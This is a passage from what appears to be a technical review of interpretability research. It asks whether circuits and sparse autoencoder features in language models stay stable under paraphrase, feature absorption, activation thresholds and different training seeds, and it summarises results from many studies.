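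Parentheses had a similar effect on phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft. In logical expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", extra parentheses never change the answer, but adding them reduced the model's performance by 40%, and its circuits differed significantly. Parentheses can change the answer when an expression includes "and". The circuits differed for those expressions too, but performance held steady. So a different circuit is a warning sign only when the change in the prompt shouldn't affect the answer.

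Even then, the warning may be false, because the copying circuits also differed without causing errors. Sun acknowledges that his measure doesn't show whether two circuits carry out the same algorithm. He considers this an advantage, since duplicate mechanisms are wasteful and a simpler model should generalize better. That may be a good reason to prefer stable circuits, but it doesn't show that unstable ones cause mistakes.

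Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, started from the mistakes. They took 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table gives the share of problems that a model solved in the original version but not in the altered one:

| Model | New names | New number format | Failures reversed by patching |
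|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong. They don't show how far overall accuracy fell, because some altered problems may have become easier.

For the last column, Han and colleagues took 60 failures per model and copied activations from the original problem into the altered one, at the tokens where the two differed. They conclude that Llama's failures depend on a narrow part of the network, while those of the other two models are spread out. Adding a correction to the model's activations repaired only 12.2% of failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral, and Llama's higher rate fits their account.

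The zero for Qwen is hard to interpret. If a patch restores all the changed tokens early enough, the model is almost back to processing the original problem and should usually solve it. Complete failure could mean that the tokens did not line up, since "$5" and "5 dollars" put the number in different places. Another of the team's tests suggests that some answers were easy to change, because switching off a single MLP block somewhere in Qwen corrected 29 of the 60 failures.

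Han and colleagues did not extract circuits for the two versions, so we can't tell from their results whether the model used a different mechanism or made an error within the same one. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) traces a simpler failure through to its repair. A model reversed its judgement of which of two numbers was larger when only the prompt format changed. Single heads were too narrow a target for the repair and full layers were too broad. It required intervening on a whole submodule of a layer, so a list of changed heads would have been a poor guide.

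### How to tell spare routes from different mechanisms

Suppose a model answers two wordings correctly, A and B, but a search returns different circuits for them. Redundant routes and different mechanisms lead to different predictions:

| Test | Spare routes for one computation | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's circuit on B | It works about as well as B's own circuit | It fails, although it works on A |
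| Disable A's circuit in the full model | Both wordings suffer about equally, or neither does | A suffers much more than B |
| Copy an intermediate result from A into B | The answer changes as predicted | The answer doesn't change in the predicted way |

For the first test, the researcher should extract several circuits per wording from fresh samples, match their sizes, and keep only the selected edges intact. Without size matching, a large circuit might pass because it contains the mechanisms for both wordings. The comparison should also include prompts on which the full model fails, because a circuit that succeeds on them, as the IOI circuit did, is not reproducing the model's behavior. Because a paraphrase moves words, the search should track which parts of the sentence each edge connects.

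The second test should disable the circuits separately and together. If the model can still do the task with either circuit disabled, but not with both disabled, it probably has redundant pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run this test on their copying circuits, so they could not establish whether the models have several independent pathways or the search returns different parts of one.

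The third test should copy a result from before the model has computed its answer. In IOI, this could be the signal that marks which name is repeated.

Yavuz shows why patching experiments need a separate control for the content of the patch. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect carried over to rephrasings and new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, so their stability under rephrasing did not show how the model recalled a particular capital.

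The researcher must also decide in advance how detailed a description of the mechanism has to be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that without a fixed level of detail, any two systems that always give the same outputs would count as having the same mechanism. But if circuits had to share every edge to count as the same, hardly any two would match.

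The agreement templates, whose circuits in GPT-2 small fall into two almost separate groups, would be a good place to start. Wu and colleagues tried only one swap there, and it worked in only one direction. This could mean that the mechanisms differ or that one circuit was missing a few edges.

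## Do sparse autoencoder features stay active when a text is reworded?

Many features stay active when the wording changes, but researchers have rarely tested this with true paraphrases, and the results depend on what they measure. In the largest test of single features, the average feature fired on roughly nine out of ten new texts like the ones that normally activate it, although a few clearly labelled features almost never did. When researchers compare all the active features at once, a reworded text usually activates a set similar but not identical to the original's. Features chosen to represent a broad concept, such as a personality trait, can work well on new text or fail almost completely.

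Features can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another, because the overall pattern of active features can stay similar even when the feature a finding relied on is no longer active.

### How often a single feature fires on similar texts

Tian and colleagues ran their main test on an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 of these were common enough to test and still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. A feature's sensitivity is again the share of ten newly generated, similar texts on which it fires.

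Most features had high sensitivity scores, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1. Low scores would matter less if they belonged mainly to features that nobody could interpret, so Tian and colleagues compared sensitivity with an automated interpretability score, which is high when a language model can use a feature's description to predict where the feature fires. The correlation was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

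Ten texts give only a rough estimate of how often any one feature fires, but chance can't explain most of these failures. A feature that fires on 90% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten only about 0.2% of the time. Among 1,347 such features, that would produce two or three low scores instead of 82. So about 6% of the features that look easiest to understand don't fire on many of the texts that fit their labels.

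The problem is worse in wider autoencoders, which have more features. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. The gap remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and the same trend appeared in a separate collection of smaller autoencoders of seven types. Feature absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one that should fire, probably contributes. At a given width, autoencoders that allow more features to be active at once did slightly better.

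These averages are probably too high for features in general. They exclude features that stop firing when their examples are shortened. Those features depend on longer context and seem especially likely to change when the surrounding text is reworded. Across 112 other autoencoders, each with at most about 65,000 features, Tian and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 0.83 before this exclusion and 0.98 after it. The two filters together also removed more features from wide autoencoders than from narrow ones, so the effect of width may be larger than it appears.

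### Similar texts are not paraphrases

One of Tian and colleagues' examples is a feature for watermelons. The texts for this feature include one on the price of a luxury melon, one on a sorbet recipe and one on a craving during pregnancy. They differ in meaning, but all contain the word "watermelon".

This test is harder than paraphrase because it changes the subject entirely, but easier because it often keeps the word that activates the feature. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and may replace that word. A feature that responds only to the spelling of "watermelon" could score 1.0 on the test but fail to activate on "the big green melon". A sensitivity of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a feature stays active in 90% of paraphrases.

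The generated texts also differ from the originals in where the trigger, the word that should activate the feature, appears. In around 30% of them, the trigger had at most five tokens before it. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but failures were more common than when the trigger came later. Eight features had near-perfect interpretability scores but never fired on the new texts, and for three of them, the cause may be that the texts began with the trigger. This is partly a flaw in the test, but paraphrases could plausibly cause the same problem because they often move a phrase to the start of a sentence.

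### Rewrites that try to remove a feature

Another way to test a feature is to edit a text so that the feature should stop firing. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* to check a detector of AI-written text that bases its decisions on SAE features with readable descriptions. They gave a language model a document and the description of one active feature, and asked the model to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. They repeated this tens of thousands of times, using 1,000 general documents and 1,000 academic peer reviews.

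They measured the absolute change in a feature's activation and divided it by the feature's typical activation. If a feature usually has a strength of 4 and falls from 5 to 3, its shift is 2/4 = 0.5. The table gives the average shifts for detectors that use only features whose descriptions passed a test of accuracy:

| Texts | Autoencoder | Targeted feature | Other active features |
|---|---|---|---|
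| General | Standard | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| General | Retrained on these texts | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| General | Retrained along with the language model | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Peer reviews | Standard | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Peer reviews | Retrained on these texts | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Peer reviews | Retrained along with the language model | 0.74 | 0.14 |

On general text, two of the three autoencoders had features that kept most of their usual strength even when the rewriter tried to remove them. This is weak evidence that features track meaning. Dugan and colleagues point out that the most frequently targeted features in these autoencoders detect punctuation and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning. Nearly all English prose has full stops, so one feature for full stops and apostrophes shifted by just 0.01, while the other features in the same documents shifted by 0.22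 on average.

Punctuation can't be the whole explanation, though. On peer reviews, features with descriptions about full stops shifted by between 0.37 and 0.92. Either the rewriter removed many full stops, or the features also respond to something their descriptions leave out. Every small shift in the table is similarly ambiguous, since the rewriter may have followed an inaccurate description and edited the wrong thing.

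The last column is more useful for judging stability because it covers features that the rewriter was not trying to change. These features shifted by 0.07–0.27 on average, which suggests that most features change little after a light edit. But an average shift of 0.12 could mean that every feature changed by 12% of its typical strength, or that about one in eight vanished and the rest didn't change. The detector also records only a feature's highest activation in the document, so a feature can disappear from the edited sentence and still look stable if it fires just as strongly in another paragraph.

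### Comparing all the active features at once

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* takes the stability of features as a starting point. It asks whether a company could hide its use of copyrighted text by paraphrasing the text before training a model on it. To produce suitable paraphrases, the researchers needed a measure of meaning that ignores wording, and they used SAE features for this purpose. Their semantic persistence score splits a document into *K* passages of prose and compares the feature activations **f** for each original passage *s*ₖ with those for its paraphrase *s*ₖ′:

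SPS = (1/*K*) Σₖ cos(**f**(*s*ₖ), **f**(*s*ₖ′))

Here cos is cosine similarity, so a score of 1 means that every passage activates the same features in the same proportions. A language model had up to three attempts to paraphrase each document. The process stopped early if an attempt had a persistence score of at least 0.60 and a word overlap of at most 0.35. Otherwise, it kept the attempt with the largest difference between persistence and overlap.

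The table shows results for five sources of text, averaged over the three language models that wrote the paraphrases. Word overlap combines shared words, three-word sequences and five-character strings. The last column shows results for a harsher version that also removed headings and replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders.

| Source | Persistence | Word overlap | Persistence with facts removed |
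|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medicine) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| arXiv (science) | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| General web pages | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Hacker News (forum) | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The scores in the first column ranged from 0.53 to 0.77 across individual paraphrasing models. These similarities are moderate, and they are somewhat inflated because the procedure favoured paraphrases with high scores.

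A score of 0.7 is also hard to judge without knowing what unrelated texts would score. Two different medical articles share a style and many general features, so their similarity could be well above zero. The harsher version, which replaces names and numbers, provides a partial comparison, and it scored lower for every source, model and layer the researchers tried. But those replacements change the wording as well as the meaning, and either change could have lowered the score.

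The other columns suggest that wording may affect persistence. The three sources with the most word overlap also have the highest persistence, and the forum posts are lowest on both. But word overlap isn't the only factor, because on arXiv papers, DeepSeek's paraphrases shared slightly fewer words with the originals than Gemini's did and still had a higher persistence score, 0.76 against 0.70.

The score measures preserved meaning only if features are stable under paraphrase, so using a high score as evidence of that stability is circular. The researchers also tried an independent check on meaning. They trained models on the original or the paraphrased texts and had other language models grade their answers to questions about the material. Training on paraphrases gave an average grade of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the originals. However, a model with no training on these texts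 scored about 47. The grades barely depended on whether a model had seen the material, so they can't establish that the paraphrases preserved its details.

The score also varies with the autoencoder. The same paraphrases averaged 0.67 at layer 12 of Gemma-2B, 0.73 at layer 17, and about 0.63 in two smaller models. The researchers conclude that no single threshold for preserved meaning works across models. The score is therefore reasonable for ranking several paraphrases of one text, but poor for deciding whether a given text has kept its meaning.

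### An exact paraphrase in chemistry

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, tested the features of a small six-layer transformer that generates molecules, using different strings for the same molecule. SMILES, the standard text notation for molecules, allows several correct strings for each one. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC, depending on which end the writer starts from. This is a cleaner test than rewording ordinary language, where people can always dispute whether two sentences mean exactly the same thing.

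Rewording barely affected the features in the first layer. The sets of active features had a Jaccard index of about 0.97, which means that sets of equal size shared about 98% of their features. The cosine similarity was about 0.94. Both measures fell in deeper layers, and cosine similarity fell more. Many of the features therefore stayed active while their strengths changed.

Rewriting a molecule from the other end mostly reorders the same symbols, like a paraphrase that has to reuse all the words of the original sentence. Features that recognize individual atoms and bonds should easily stay active, so the high score in the first layer is not surprising. It does not show whether features would stay active if a paraphrase used different words.

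The drop in deeper layers is more informative, since the molecule is identical by definition and so lost meaning can't be the cause. Varadi and colleagues attribute it to the order in which the model processes the symbols. A transformer of this kind has no access to later symbols, so after the first symbol it has information about only a carbon atom in CCO and only an oxygen atom in OCC. The deeper features seem to represent how far the model has got through writing the molecule as well as what the molecule contains. Paraphrases in English also change the order of information, so they could plausibly have the same effect.

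Unfamiliarity with the alternative strings may also contribute, because the model had trained on only one standard string per molecule. A language model has usually trained on many phrasings of a common request, so ordinary paraphrases should be less disruptive. Autoencoders with more features were less stable in the chemistry results, as in those from language. Tian and colleagues found the same trend with a very different test, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of either method.

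### Features for personality traits

Researchers who want to monitor or control a model often start with a broad concept and look for a feature that represents it. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this for the five main personality traits in psychology, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one ends with the reaction of someone who scores high on the trait and the other with that of someone who scores low.

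Zhang and colleagues required a feature to fire on more than 20% of the sentences of at least one kind, and the counts for the two kinds had to differ by more than 80 sentences out of 500. They then tested whether changing the features altered the model's answers, and picked one working feature per trait for closer study.

To see whether the selection depended on wording, they had another language model paraphrase all 500 pairs for each trait and repeated the counts. All five features passed again:

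| Trait | High-trait sentences, original | High-trait sentences, paraphrased | Low-trait sentences, paraphrased | Difference after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | about 347 | 349 | 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | about 429 | 446 | 148 | 298 |
| Agreeableness | about 202 | 224 | 64 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | about 322 | 252 | 101 | 151 |
| Openness | about 234 | 208 | 113 | 95 |

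The original counts in the first column of numbers are estimates calculated from percentages that Zhang and colleagues report in a separate analysis of which tokens activate each feature.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of stable features, because the texts really are paraphrases and the features represent abstract concepts. But passing the threshold again shows only limited stability. The neuroticism feature fired on about 22% fewer high-trait sentences after paraphrasing, and the openness feature passed the threshold by only 15 sentences. The counts also don't show whether a feature fired on the same sentences both times. The agreeableness feature fired on 202 original and 224 paraphrased sentences, which add up to fewer than 500, so in principle every paraphrase it fired on could have come from an original it didn't fire on.

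The paraphrases were also fairly mild. In one example, the original offers "warm, empathetic support" after a break-up and mentions kindness and hope, while the paraphrase offers "gentle, understanding encouragement" with compassion and optimism. The agreeableness feature often fires on words such as "gently", "empathy", "compassion" and "encouragement", so the paraphraser replaced some trait words with related ones. Its instructions described the trait, which may have encouraged this. A harder paraphrase would show the same kindness without naming it, for instance by having the speaker bring soup and stay for the evening.

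The conscientiousness feature is an exception. It fires almost entirely at the full stop that ends the sentence, yet it fired on 349 high-trait sentences and only 20 low-trait ones. Both kinds of sentence end the same way, so the feature must be responding to more than punctuation. The model has probably gathered information about the whole sentence by that point, and the feature picks it up there. That would help explain why the count barely changed under paraphrase, since the feature doesn't need any particular word and nearly every sentence still ends with a full stop.

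A feature can fire reliably and still have little effect on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues describe another conscientiousness feature that was active on 88.4% of high-trait sentences and 9.6% of low-trait ones, separating the two better than the chosen feature did on the paraphrases. When they forced its activation up or down, the model's answers hardly changed.

### A feature for answerable questions

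A broad concept should also carry over to texts that differ in more than wording. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, meaning whether a model can recognize that a question has an answer. This is a harder test than paraphrase because both the questions and their presentation change.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested autoencoders with about 131,000 features at two layers of Gemma 2. The researchers took 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They recorded every feature's activation at the last token and looked for the single features that best separated the two groups. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which use a weighted combination of all the numbers in the residual stream to predict whether a question is answerable.

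The features did worse than the probes on the type of question used to find the features. This is unsurprising, because a probe can use everything in the residual stream, while a single feature is one direction that the autoencoder learned for another purpose. On new datasets, the features' results ranged from almost random to better than the probes'. So some features seemed to capture answerability in general, while others probably responded to something that merely correlates with it in SQuAD, such as how its unanswerable questions are phrased.

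Heindrich and colleagues therefore call for ways to predict which features will generalize. The researchers chose features for their high accuracy on the original dataset, and some of those features later failed, so high accuracy there isn't enough to predict generalization. Reading the features at the last token may add to the problem, because a new dataset can put different material at the end of the prompt. A feature might then miss an answerable question even though the model represented it as answerable at an earlier token.

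## Why can a feature go silent when the meaning has not changed?

A paraphrase slightly shifts the vector that the autoencoder breaks down into features. A feature can then become inactive because its score was barely above the activation threshold, because a more specific feature activates instead, or because it responded to the original wording rather than the meaning. The feature is working as it should only in the last case.

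### Just above the cut-off

A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 128 keeps only the 128 highest-scoring features, so it drops the feature ranked 129th even if its score is almost the same as the one ranked 128th. Huang and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, in which a sentence describing ad blockers as "the enemy" of publishers was reworded to use "adversaries". One feature fell from 128th place to 134th and was dropped.

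The feature's score had been only 0.018 above the cut-off. A feature's margin *m* is how far its score is above the cut-off. If a paraphrase changes that margin by η, the feature goes silent when η is below −*m*. If η were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, a feature with a margin of 0.1 would go silent about 42% of the time, and one with a margin of 1 about 2% of the time.

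Features that scored close to the cut-off were more likely to go silent after a paraphrase. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by how far they scored above the cut-off. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the features in the nearest group and 0.6% in the farthest. The 94.1% figure is suspiciously high, because even a feature right at the cut-off should survive about half the time if scores rise as often as they fall.

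Part of the excess may come from how the team counted. At large *k*, the lowest selected scores are often negative, so those features stay at zero. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include selected features that were already at zero. The feature in the ad-blocker example may have been one of them.

There is also a selection effect. A feature that only just fires on the original text may do so because of the particular wording, so its score will tend to be lower on any other version. A check on Gemma-2-9B supports this and avoids the counting problem by using a JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a separate threshold for each feature instead of keeping the top *k*. Paraphrasing switched off 61.8% of the active features nearest their thresholds, 1.5% of the farthest and about 24% overall. In the nearest group, the average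 score fell from 0.10 above the threshold to 0.34 below it. Thin margins are therefore a problem for other autoencoders with a sharp threshold too.

On this account, strong features should stay active, and a test with synonyms suggests that they do. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a language model to replace one word of a prompt with a synonym. Only 66–73% of the original prompt's active features stayed active, depending on the model and autoencoder, but none of the five strongest ever switched off.

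### More active features, thinner margins

Developers often raise *k* when they make an autoencoder wider. Huang and colleagues varied the two separately. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width hardly changed it. The same increase in *k* reduced the widest autoencoder's reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, so a higher *k* makes an autoencoder more accurate but its rare features less reliable.

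Their explanation is that features crowd together near the selection cutoff. The share of texts where the last selected feature and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10% to 54%. When features are this close, a small change in wording can reorder them.

Crowding can't explain every case where a feature goes silent, though. When the 128th-highest score is negative, every feature with a positive score is in the top 128, so other features can't displace it. Such a feature becomes inactive only if its own score falls to zero or below.

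Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a term to the training objective. For each feature *i* that is active on the original text, the term looks at its score *a*ᵢ on the paraphrase and adds a penalty proportional to

max(0, 0.01 − (*a*ᵢ − *B*))

where *B* is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cut-off, in 129th to 136th place. If *B* is 0.80, a feature that scores 0.70 on the paraphrase incurs a penalty of 0.11, and one that scores 0.82 incurs none. Training therefore pushes features that were active on the original to outrank their nearest rivals on the paraphrase.

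The table compares this with two alternatives, using the texts on which the team chose its settings:

| Added training term | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Features that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Keep active features above their rivals | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Make the two sets of active features agree | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Widen the gap at the cut-off | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |

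On a separate collection of 1,712 pairs, the repair raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 and increased reconstruction error by about 1%. Widening the gap on every text halved the share of cases with a small gap, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less reliable.

The repair made features fire more readily in general, so the gain may be less useful than it looks. In a related test, the share of rare features that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share that fired on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the first increase could therefore come from features firing more often on any text.

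The 45.2% figure is odd because "rare" features are supposed to fire on at most 5% of activations. This is probably because the team gave the autoencoder the residual stream averaged over all of a text's tokens, instead of one token at a time as is normal. The results may not apply to features read at single tokens. The repair also did not help on Gemma-2-9B, where sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639, and it added only 1.7 points on a small Qwen model.

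### When a specific feature takes over

Suppose a model represents two facts about the token "short": it is the word "short", and it starts with S. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each fact has to activate both. But every "short" starts with S, so training can reduce the number of active features by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. The general "starts with S" feature then stays off on that token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption.

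The saving is easy to calculate. Let **s** and **w** be the directions for "starts with S" and "short", at right angles and each of length 1:

- **Separate features:** **x** = 1·**s** + 1·**w**. Two features are active, with a total activation of 2.
- **Absorption:** **x** = √2·**d**, where **d** = (**s** + **w**)/√2. One feature is active, with a total activation of about 1.41.

Both versions rebuild **x** perfectly. Training that rewards sparsity favours the second, whether it penalizes total activation or limits the number of active features.

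Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the autoencoder's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

The "short" example comes from Gemma-2 2B. One feature in layer 3 fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. Disabling the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, disabling that feature no longer had a significant effect. So the model still had and used the information that "short" starts with S, but a researcher who watched only the general feature would have concluded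 that it didn't.

A paraphrase could easily trigger this. If "a small delay" becomes "a short delay", the meaning and even the first letter stay the same, but the "starts with S" feature switches off. Chanin and colleagues didn't test paraphrases. They studied spelling because they could check the right answer for every token. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* points out that for a topic such as Alaska, nobody knows beforehand that the model has a feature for it. Features that matter more than first letters could have the same gaps. For example, a general feature for dangerous requests might fail to fire when a paraphrase names a particular explosive that has its own feature.

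Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wide autoencoders and in those with few active features. The real rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted a case only if the general feature was completely off and one other feature clearly dominated.

A small *k* encourages absorption, but a large *k* leaves rare features with thin margins. This tradeoff may explain why sensitivity fell with greater width in Tian and colleagues' tests but with a larger *k* in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Absorption should be more common in Tian and colleagues' autoencoders because they were much wider, with up to a million features compared with about 12,000 in the main GPT-2 experiments.

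Feature splitting is a milder problem. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". A paraphrase that moves "lions" to the start of a sentence would switch the first off and the second on. Researchers can detect such a pair with a simple test, because a classifier that uses both features does noticeably better than one that uses either alone. They can then treat the two as one feature. Absorption is harder to correct for because the exceptions are scattered across individual words.

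### Features that respond to the wording

A feature that detects words starting with "wr" is working correctly if it goes silent when a paraphrase replaces "wrong" with "incorrect". This still counts as a miss in a sensitivity score, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that an autoencoder loses 40% of the meaning. Huang and colleagues do not determine how many of the features that drop out represent concepts a person would care about.

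Such features may be common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, had a language model describe thousands of features in GPT-2. Many descriptions mentioned prefixes, capital letters, punctuation or fragments such as "Tor" and "cran". But the descriptions don't always make clear whether a feature depends on exact wording. One feature was described as the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions that express purpose, so it is unclear whether it would fire on "in order to".

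A researcher could also test whether a feature tracks words or meaning by reversing the paraphrase test, keeping the words the same while changing the meaning. A feature that fires on "bank" in sentences about both rivers and money is probably tracking the word, which would explain why it doesn't fire on "lender."

### Is the model fragile, or the dictionary?

A feature can go silent because the model represents the two wordings very differently, which any accurate dictionary of features would show, or because the dictionary is inaccurate. The "short" example suggests the dictionary is at fault, because the model could still use the first letter when the general feature was off. Li and colleagues also found that deliberately chosen changes to an input can alter an autoencoder's feature activations while barely affecting the model's own representation.

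Another way to separate the two is to keep the model and its training texts the same and rebuild the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

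Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained in separate runs on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Smaller autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and even across nine runs, about 35% of the features from one run had no counterpart in any other. Many of these unmatched features had clear labels, so a single run misses features that people could have interpreted.

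Absorption is probably not the main reason. Paulo and Belrose point out that it becomes more common when fewer features are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes made their autoencoders agree more with each other.

To study the features that don't reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About half of the features in a given run were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" was more common in descriptions of stable features, at 32.0% compared with 4.1%. Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

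The unstable features differed between runs, but their directions spanned much the same subspace (the set of all vectors that combinations of them can produce), so they were not random noise. Two runs can cover the same subspace with different features, just as two people can describe positions on the same map with differently rotated grids. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

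In GPT-2, however, the region is large. By their measure, it has about 59–65% as many effective dimensions as the full residual stream, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The overlap between runs is therefore less impressive than it would be for small subspaces. Basis choice may also not explain every unstable feature.

### Can a good label settle the matter?

A clear label is weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders with baselines in which some of the usually trained parts were fixed at random values or restricted by them. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They also scored close to normal autoencoders on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against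 0.72).

The most successful baseline was only partly random. Its feature directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves room for a sizeable learned component. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62. They present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that autoencoders learn nothing.

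Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Checking whether features reappear across training seeds can reveal a failure that description scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features were stable across runs, yet many still received high scores for their descriptions.

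Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report this kind of consistency. Otherwise, nobody can reuse the labels from one run in the next, and a circuit built from features may be an artifact of the random seed. They also argue that a way of dividing up the model's activity is more useful if other people can reproduce it, in reply to the objection that features need only be useful.

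Song and colleagues are also more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose, reporting a consistency score of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Their score averages the similarity of all matched pairs, whereas Paulo and Belrose count the pairs that pass a threshold of 0.7. Four pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65 would average 0.80, although only two pass the threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the most consistent features. Even so, these differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent types, while Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than older autoencoders that penalize total activation, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

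### How seed stability bears on paraphrase

A seed test checks whether features persist across dictionaries trained with different random seeds, with the text held fixed. It doesn't measure whether a feature in one dictionary still fires when the text is paraphrased. None of these teams measured both kinds of stability for the same features, so the evidence linking the two is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that features that fail to reappear across training runs also tend to be unreliable under paraphrase. Raising *k* worsens both problems. In GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappear rose from 5.3% at *k* = 32 to 11.8% at *k* = 80, and rare features became less reliable under paraphrase over a similar range. Rare features also do badly on both tests. Song and colleagues found an average similarity across runs of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common,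 although these groups contained only 127 and 33 features. If unstable features often detect fragments of words, a paraphrase that replaces those words should also switch the features off.

Paulo and Belrose found that wider autoencoders agree less across random seeds, but width made little difference to paraphrase stability in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

A direct test would take one autoencoder and compare how often each feature reappears in other runs with how often it survives a paraphrase. The two rates could easily differ. For example, one stable feature listed by Gerasimov and colleagues responds to "no longer" and related negations. It reappears in nearly every run, but it might well switch off if "no longer works" became "has stopped working".

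## Which is more stable when circuits and features are compared on the same tasks?

On the same tasks, a model's large components recur across prompts far more reliably than its features do. But much of that advantage comes from components the model uses for every task, and the main comparison used different examples rather than rewordings of the same ones.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of either circuits or features, and these studies use different models and tasks, so a difference in stability could come from the experimental setup instead of the unit studied. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, avoided this problem by applying one procedure to units of different sizes. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science exam questions. They tested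 five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

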